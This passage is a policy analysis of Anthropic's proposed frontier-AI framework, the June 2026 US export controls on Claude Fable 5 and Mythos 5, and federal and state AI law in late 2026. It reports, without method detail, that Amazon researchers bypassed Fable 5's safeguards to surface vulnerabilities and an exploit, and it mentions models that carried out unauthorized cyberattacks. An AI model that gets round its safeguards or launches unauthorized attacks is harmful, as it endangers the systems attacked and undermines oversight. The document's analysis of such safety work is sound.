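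The gap might also have exempted Claude Fable 5, which went on general sale in June. A general release requires a system card if the model is materially more capable than any the company has "previously deployed", or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable one. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic rated as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. If the April release counts as deployment, Anthropic could have argued that Fable 5 was not materially more capable and had more safeguards, so neither model needed a card. A regulator might answer that vetting users is itself a safeguard, and that Anthropic dropped it for Fable 5. The gap looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it by requiring a card for any release outside the company.

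The security duties fit Mythos Preview better. A developer's security program would have to include controls on trusted partners' access, and partners who received a version with reduced safeguards would need protections in proportion to the harm a thief could do with it. These duties matter because about fifty organizations have access, and the model could be stolen from any of them.

The Agency, the government body that would enforce the rules, would probably have had no grounds to act in April. It could act if a document were overdue, but none would have been. It could also act if the company or its evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the model "as deployed", but a model available only to selected defenders would probably have passed. That is the right result if the restricted release was reasonable.

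Selling Mythos Preview generally would have been a harder case. Anthropic believed in April that it lacked safeguards that would reliably block the most dangerous outputs, so an honest assessment would have shown the Agency a violation. A more optimistic developer could have disagreed, since nobody had shown that the model could take over a well-defended network. The framework sets no threshold for how likely a disaster must be before the risk is "significant", so the result would depend heavily on the evaluator.

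Even then, the Agency would be acting after the release. Limits on a model already in use are practical when the company runs it on its own servers and can switch it off. If the company had published the model's weights, nobody could recall the copies, so the framework is weakest against releases of this kind.

### The June 2026 export controls

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all its customers because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

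Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm advised companies to look for every internal tool that might use either model, including tools that switch automatically to the newest version.

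The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

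Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion. But it also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had restricted a model whose original safeguards its own experts rated highly.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).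 Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed.

| | Commerce Department, June 2026 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export controls, on national security grounds | A new law on the most powerful models |
| Reason for acting | A reported bypass, with no specifics in the letter | One of four listed violations |
| Who decides | The department, with immediate effect | The Agency, or a court if Congress adds that safeguard |
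| Whose access it limits | Foreign nationals, in the US or abroad | Potentially everyone's |
| How it ends | Negotiation, new safeguards and commitments | The company corrects the violation or wins in court |

An opponent of new legislation could cite the events of June as evidence that the government already has enough power. Officials acted within three days of the launch and secured new safeguards and promises 18 days later. According to Sobhan, they also persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners just by asking. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* predicted that such interventions would become more frequent, and suggested that a government willing to block models over hacking might also stop companies from fully automating AI development.

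Export controls are an odd way to address this threat. They restrict access by nationality, but an American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign criminal can. Americans lost access to Fable 5 under the June order only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign, and a company with better identity checks could have kept selling to US citizens. The order also applied to only one developer. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", which is an exaggeration if other companies could also negotiate an end to their restrictions in three weeks. Still, other developers couldn't tell from the order how to avoid a similar one.

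OpenAI's Sam Altman also thought the process was not ideal, and some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch". LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that the episode showed the need to address national security risks in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". These complaints are compatible with the view that the government can already act. It could take a model away from people, but outsiders had no clear way to know when it would do so again.

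Anthropic's framework would have given them better notice, but it might have been too rigid for this kind of problem. None of the four violations clearly covers a bypass that a third party discovers after release. The bypass alone also wouldn't have been a critical safety incident, which requires something like stolen weights or actual harm. If Congress had also adopted the optional rule barring the Agency from using its own judgment of risk, the Agency would have had to wait for the company or its evaluator to revise an assessment. Waiting would have done little damage in June if Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor, but it could be disastrous if a bypass were serious.

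Anthropic proposed part of a solution when the controls ended. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting a way to grade bypasses on four criteria:

- how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or learn it

The Amazon finding would score low on the first of these, at least by Anthropic's account. A scale like this could give an agency a clearer basis for deciding whether to act. For now it is voluntary, and companies whose models it would grade are helping to write it.

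### Objections to the design

Size thresholds are the easiest part of the framework to criticize. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation, or a small company builds a good hacking system around cheap models, the rules won't cover them. Anthropic concedes the first point, and AISLE's experiments with small models suggest that the second is already a problem for vulnerability discovery. The thresholds fit exploit-building better, because Mythos Preview had a much clearer lead there and the largest developers will probably be first to reach each new level of capability.

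That lead lasts only some months. Anthropic's researchers expected models like Mythos to be widely available by May 2027, and the Agency would need to review its criteria only once a year. Once that lead ends, the framework's main protection is its resilience measures, which would also help against an attacker using a foreign model that no US agency could regulate.

The framework is also difficult to apply to open-weight models. It does not exempt them, so a large company that publishes its weights would have to test and report like any other. But users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so a sensible evaluator would have to judge an open model as if it had no safeguards. That might make it illegal to release the most capable open models. Some people would welcome that, but developers like Mistral would see it as confirmation that closed-model companies had written the rules to benefit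 themselves.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has questioned whether the power to block would cover a developer's own use of a model. A court could read the framework's remedies either way. They concern "deployment", which usually means releasing a product, but elsewhere Anthropic writes of models that a company "deploys internally" and wants risk reports to consider them.

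Amodei's November proposal would extend the blocking power to internal training, so he seems to have accepted at least part of the objection.

Another objection is that a ban on a model also takes it away from defenders. In June the shutdown cut Glasswing partners off from Mythos 5. Some US organizations regained access after two weeks, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for others at the end of the month. The partners could still use Anthropic's other models, but the shutdown did not affect attackers who were using another developer's model.

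The framework is more flexible than a ban. In extreme cases the Agency could seek limits on who uses a model, which would allow a restricted release like April's. Anthropic also wants the government to help developers build the vetting and monitoring that would let them give hacking tools to large numbers of defenders. But safeguards still hinder some defenders, because someone checking their own code for flaws makes much the same request as someone looking for a way in. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Blocking fewer requests would help more defenders and probably some attackers too.

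The remaining objection is about competition. Good safeguards take a lot of people. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, and the government, outside organizations and its own testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. A company that had only just crossed the threshold would struggle to match that effort.

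The thresholds do at least exempt small companies. Those companies had a more immediate complaint in August, when the White House agreed on a testing process with some large companies and declined to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that much of the industry still didn't know which models the process covered. Rules that only the biggest companies have read seem more likely to favor those companies than published rules that exempt everyone else.

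### Federal and state law at the end of 2026

That unpublished process came from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop tests of AI models' hacking abilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before release.

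The order focuses on the danger that Mythos Preview illustrated, but it gives officials no power to block a model. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licenses or advance clearance. Yet by the end of the month Lutnick was writing, in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A company that had watched the June episode might reasonably doubt how voluntary the review was.

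The tests and the threshold are classified. The White House chose to keep the rest of the process private too, though it is unclassified, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Some details leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the process covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It is stricter than Anthropic's framework on internal use, because a company would have to limit its own employees' access to a model during the government's review and keep detailed logs.

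Keeping the hacking tests secret is defensible, since details could help attackers or let companies train their models to pass. It is harder to justify hiding who must take the tests and what happens afterward. The secrecy also leaves the public with less information than before. The Center for AI Safety cited reports that, a few days after the June order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

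Binding rules for frontier developers therefore come mainly from state transparency laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed a frontier safety bill shortly before the executive order.

The Great American AI Act, a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's wording could override all three of the states' frontier laws. The draft would also give CAISI a permanent legal basis. LawAI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

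The administration has also challenged state AI laws in court. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk, but the lawsuit might discourage state legislators who are considering stricter frontier laws.

In September, three senators were negotiating a bill closer to what Anthropic wants: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision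 in federal court.

The Senate draft is tougher than the version of Anthropic's framework in which the Agency has to sue first, because the model would presumably stay off the market unless the company won in court. It would address one of Zvi Mowshowitz's main complaints about Anthropic's draft bill but, like that bill, it would override state laws. The senators had not published a text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

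Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, making it more favorable to regulation. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a republished Reuters report, says that Trahan plans a bill requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and that she will seek to clarify when companies are liable for harm their systems cause. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies. Senate Democrats were debating how to move quickly, and one senator proposed a select committee on AI, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

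Preemption may be easier to settle than it was in June. Ted Lieu told CNBC that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill with a federal privacy standard that states could exceed. Amodei wanted roughly the same arrangement for AI by November. But that arrangement would offer little to Republicans who see overriding state laws as the main purpose of a federal bill, and Democrats will need some of their votes.

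Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, can veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes this as pressure toward lighter rules that the president might sign. Disclosure and outside testing seem more likely to survive such a compromise than a power to block models, which Anthropic added to its requests after Mythos.

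Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect. Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year, which would make the rules harder to veto. He also thinks a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition. That may be true, but Anthropic argued for having the rules in place before the crisis.

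The case for acting no longer rests on Mythos Preview alone. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), a December article on the party's plans, opened with models that had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. Rules about who may buy a model do little to prevent such attacks, so lawmakers responding to them will probably emphasize testing and internal use more than Anthropic's June framework did.

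Democrats can seek information from AI companies without the president. In October, Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases of their AI tools acting in ways their designers did not intend. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to compel testimony, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas already wants AI executives to testify under oath.
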